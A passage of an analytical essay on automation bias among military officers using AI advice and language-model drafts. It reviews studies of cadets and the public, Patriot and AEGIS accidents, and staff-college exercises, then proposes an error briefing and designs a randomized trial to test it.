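In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task and compared their answers before and after they received advice. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew more. Few participants were at the top of this range, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, though the researchers' measure also included familiarity and experience.

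Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer correctly, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

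These percentages probably understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals seem to include trials in which the AI system was right. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four in nine of those should have included AI advice, which makes about 524 trials, close to the 516 the study reports. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the cadets followed about 8% of the wrong ones and the public about 18%. The study's regression, which covers only wrong recommendations, gives almost the same figures (8.3% and 18.2%).

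The same problem makes the study's figures for rejecting correct advice, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, hard to use. If only half of the trials contained correct advice, these figures would mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer when the AI system agreed. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice, but little evidence on whether they made full use of correct advice.

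The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. This is possible, but they did not randomly assign the training. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who can recognise an aircraft need advice less. The groups still differed after adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it.

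Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when they were told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). In the experiment, this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' confidence well founded, and outside the laboratory it often would be. But officers who hear that a model has passed many tests may similarly accept more of its output, including the parts that are wrong.

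### Patriot and AEGIS

Accidents with missile defences offer some evidence on training that lasts years rather than minutes. In their 2024 case studies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's AEGIS, a similar system. Both can identify aircraft and fire missiles automatically. The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode, and critics said that its training emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total. In some cases an operator had confirmed an attack on a misidentified target, which is a commission error.

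The Navy gave people more of the work and taught them that AEGIS could fail. Even so, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues conclude that sceptical training cannot prevent every accident and that people may not trust a system when it is right.

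The comparison is weak evidence about training in either direction. The training manual quoted to illustrate the Navy's scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned. According to the case study, the crew also did not seem to recognise the correct information, which suggests confusion under stress more than distrust of AEGIS. And since nobody knows how many errors each service's operators caught, the accidents cannot show which training worked better. The case studies do give a good reason to include underreliance in any briefing, because an officer who learns only to distrust a system may reject a warning that could save lives.

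### Language models in staff exercises

Section chiefs at Fort Polk caught the errors in the model's drafts, which the three officers attribute to the chiefs' refusal to treat AI output as validated. This shows that experienced staff can find such errors. But the officers could list only the errors that someone noticed, and all the errors they describe were statements in the output. If a model left out a task from the division's order and nobody noticed, the omission would not appear in their account. They also had no comparison group, so their belief that training and discipline made the difference is only an informed opinion.

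The Marine Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, write that the students were well aware that models hallucinate, or produce false statements. The students used the model most for work outside their specialties. An artillery officer, for instance, was much keener to consult it when planning supplies than when planning artillery.

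Using a model for subjects outside one's own field may be sensible, but it increases the need for checking where officers are least able to do it. Trials with civilian users suggest that people reject wrong advice more readily when they know the subject. A warning that models hallucinate would have told the college's students nothing new, but a rule that a specialist must review any output from outside the user's field might have helped. The college collected surveys and usage figures but did not measure errors, so Chapa and Cantu's evidence can indicate where the risk lies but not how many mistakes followed.

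Models can also reduce errors, including omissions. After a November 2025 exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reported that AI output had exposed important details that human work might have missed. The news release does not support this claim with a count of what each side missed. The Air Force has stronger evidence. In a later round of its experiments, described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the best of several AI tools produced plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. If that result holds for ordinary staff work, a briefing that made officers discard a model's drafts would probably increase the total number of errors.

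### Current guidance and training

Governments already treat training as a remedy for automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train users, in part to reduce the risk of this bias.

The US Marine Corps has unusually direct rules. Its December 2024 instruction was to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" (Breaking Defense, 2025). In January 2026, it made GenAI.mil, the US military's platform for language models, its standard tool for general work. *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026) reports that users must independently verify results before putting them in official products and remain accountable for what they produce. In the experiments, accountability helped students but had no detectable effect when researchers assigned it to airline pilots,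 who, like officers, already answered for their work.

The Marine Corps also warns that AI outputs may be incomplete, but the practical advice is better suited to catching false statements than omissions. Semper Admin Portal's *Practical AI Use for Marines* advises users to verify every fact, citation and number. A Marine could do all of this without discovering that the model had left something out, because each check starts from something in the output.

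All Marines must also complete an online course on AI by the end of 2026. The course takes about 45 minutes and Marines take it only once, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*. A Marine Corps spokesman told Task & Purpose that the course emphasises awareness and practical use rather than technical expertise. If people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias, as Horowitz and Kahn found, a short introduction could make some beginners more vulnerable. Their survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect, but the finding is a good reason to test one.

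Much of the other training aims to get people to use the tools. When the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched GenAI.mil, it offered sessions "designed to build confidence in using AI". It also claimed that connecting the model to web search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, the Marine Corps' AI lead calls training the key to driving adoption, and senior officials put the number of users at 1.5 million. Building confidence is useful for people who avoid a helpful tool, but it is the wrong aim for those who already accept its output too readily.

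Coverage also seems uneven. A reservist told DefenseScoop he was surprised by how little information he had received about the platform, and NGAUS, the association of National Guard officers, reports that individual states run the Guard's training. No armed force appears to have published a comparison of errors by trained and untrained users. Completion rates and user numbers don't show whether trained users catch more mistakes.

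### A movement plan with two errors

Suppose a staff officer has to move a company of tanks, each weighing about 65 tonnes, to a new position overnight. The officer gives a language model the higher headquarters' order, a description of the route and an engineer report, and asks for a movement plan. The draft gives the first bridge's capacity as 80 tonnes, but the engineer report gives it as 50. The draft also leaves out a second river, which is clearly marked on the officer's map and has no bridge. The timetable looks complete, but it omits the engineers and the several extra hours the tanks will need to cross that river.

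Sending the tanks over the first bridge would be a commission error, and arranging nothing for the second river would be an omission error. Three groups of officers could receive this draft with the instructions from the W/PANES briefing experiment:

- The may-verify group hears that it can check the draft against the documents and the map.
- The must-verify group hears that it must check every statement in the draft.
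- The error-briefing group receives the same order, an explanation of both kinds of error, and advice to search the map and documents for anything left out.

The table gives rough predictions for 100 officers in each group.

| Instruction | Would accept the false bridge capacity | Would miss the second river |
|---|---|---|
| May verify | 50 | 40 |
| Must verify | 43 | 40 |
| Error briefing | 34 | 30 to 40 |

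The figure of 50 is a compromise. Students on W/PANES followed 64% of wrong directives under the ordinary instruction, and people advised by a language model on law-school logic questions accepted 56% of wrong advice, but the West Point cadets followed only about 8%. The true figure for officers could be anywhere in that range. The other two numbers in the column come from applying the students' proportional improvements to 50.

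The order of the first column deserves more confidence than its numbers. Officers given an error briefing would probably catch more false capacities than officers given a may-verify instruction (perhaps a 75% chance), because the students improved and officers have more time to check. It is close to a guess whether the briefing would also beat a must-verify instruction, since the difference between those two groups of students could easily have been due to chance. The must-verify instruction might work better with officers than it did with students, because a bridge capacity is a single number that officers can look up in a report. That depends largely on whether they compare the capacity they were given with the report or only confirm that the report mentions the bridge, since people in the Berlin experiments sometimes opened the right readings without taking in what they showed.

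The figure of 40 for the river is close to the 41% of unannounced events that students with an aid missed in the baseline experiment. A must-verify instruction would probably make little difference, because an officer who checks each sentence of the draft will find none about the second river. This prediction rests mostly on that reasoning, because the student evidence on omissions is weak. Officers who plan movements for a living may look for rivers out of habit, and all three groups would then do much better than the figures in the table.

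The error briefing could work better on omissions here than it did on W/PANES, because an officer can trace a route once and be finished, whereas the students had to keep scanning for the whole session. The most promising version would ask officers to list the river crossings from the map before they opened the draft. A river missing from the draft would then show up as a disagreement with their list. Making the list takes some of the time that the model was meant to save, and nobody has tested this version on staff work, so the range of 30 to 40 is deliberately cautious.

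### Whether to brief officers anyway

Briefing 100 officers for 45 minutes each would take 75 hours of their time, less than a single column of tanks stuck at a bridge could waste in one night. The students' results suggest that the briefing would prevent some commission errors. If only one in ten of those officers caught one more serious error in a year, the time would be well spent.

Excessive doubt may also do less harm in staff work than it did in some of the trials with civilians. Estonian students who rejected a correct recommendation could not go back to it, but an officer who doubts a correct bridge capacity can look it up, lose two minutes and keep the figure. This holds only if the officer has a good source and enough time. Doubt can do much more harm in air defence when an aircraft is approaching.

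The main danger is that a headquarters will count the briefing as a safeguard and remove a better one. Suppose 100 drafts contain a false bridge capacity, unbriefed officers accept 60 of them, and a second reviewer catches half of the ones the officers accept. Thirty false capacities then get into orders. If a briefing reduces the number that officers accept to 40 and the reviewer stays, only 20 get through. But if the commander drops the reviewer because the officers now have training, all 40 get through, which is 10 more than before the briefing.

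A rule that makes the user accountable can encourage this mistake, because having someone sign for the output looks like a safeguard. Patriot operators were also nominally in control when they confirmed attacks on friendly aircraft. Omissions make the problem worse. An officer who has carefully verified every statement in a draft may be more certain that the plan is complete, even though checking those statements could not have revealed that the draft left out a river.

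On balance, officers should receive the briefing, since it takes little time and probably prevents some commission errors. Commanders should assume it does not reduce omission errors until someone shows that it does, and they should keep the engineer's review of the route. If more training time is available, practice with planted errors may well be a better use of it, provided the errors include omissions as well as false statements.

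### A trial to settle the question

Researchers could test the briefing on staff college students, who are experienced officers and already spend much of their time on planning exercises. They would randomly assign the officers to four groups. Three groups would receive a model's drafts, each with a different instruction (may-verify, must-verify or error-briefing). The fourth would plan without a model, to show how many omissions officers make on their own.

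The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% level, the number in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 allows for the chance of missing a real effect. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises the number of officers per group to 64, so four groups need 256. This is feasible, since 236 cadets completed the 12-minute West Point survey for a tiny amount of course credit, though a planning exercise would take much longer. If officers worked in teams instead of alone, the trial would need 64 teams in each group.

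Each officer would work through several short planning problems with a folder of sources. The researchers would plant a total of six false statements and six omissions in the drafts, all of which a careful reader could find by checking the folder. Using only one error of each type would lose most of the trial's statistical power. With a single false bridge capacity, a trial with 64 officers per group could reliably detect a fall from 50% to about 26%, but not a fall of a third. Most statements in the drafts must be correct so that officers don't start to treat the exercise as a hunt for mistakes.

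The researchers would count four things:

- false statements that officers carried into their final plans
- omitted facts that they failed to act on
- correct statements that they removed or changed for the worse
- time spent on each plan, including which sources they opened

The third count would show whether a briefing had only made officers more suspicious. The record of opened sources would help to distinguish officers who never opened the engineer report from those who opened it and still accepted the wrong capacity.

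The trial should name its main comparison in advance. Comparing the error briefing with the must-verify instruction would be most useful, because the Marine Corps already has an order to verify and needs to know whether an explanation adds anything. Since there are two main outcomes, false statements and omissions, a strict design would split the 5% risk of a false positive between them, which raises the required sample size to about 77 per group.

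Measuring the effect on omissions may take an even larger trial. If omissions vary among officers as much as they did among students, a reduction of a third would be only about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and detecting it reliably would take about 150 to 175 officers per group. With 64 per group, the researchers should report the range of effects consistent with the data, which would extend about 0.35 of a standard deviation either side of the result. If that range excluded any useful reduction, commanders would have good grounds for relying on independent checks against omissions. Otherwise, the researchers would need to recruit more officers before concluding that the briefing had failed.

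A second set of problems two or three months later, with no reminder, would test whether the effect lasts. The Marine Corps could run a simpler version of this test with its own course while some Marines haven't taken it yet. It could randomly choose who takes the course first, give everyone the same flawed drafts before the second group starts, and publish both groups' error rates.
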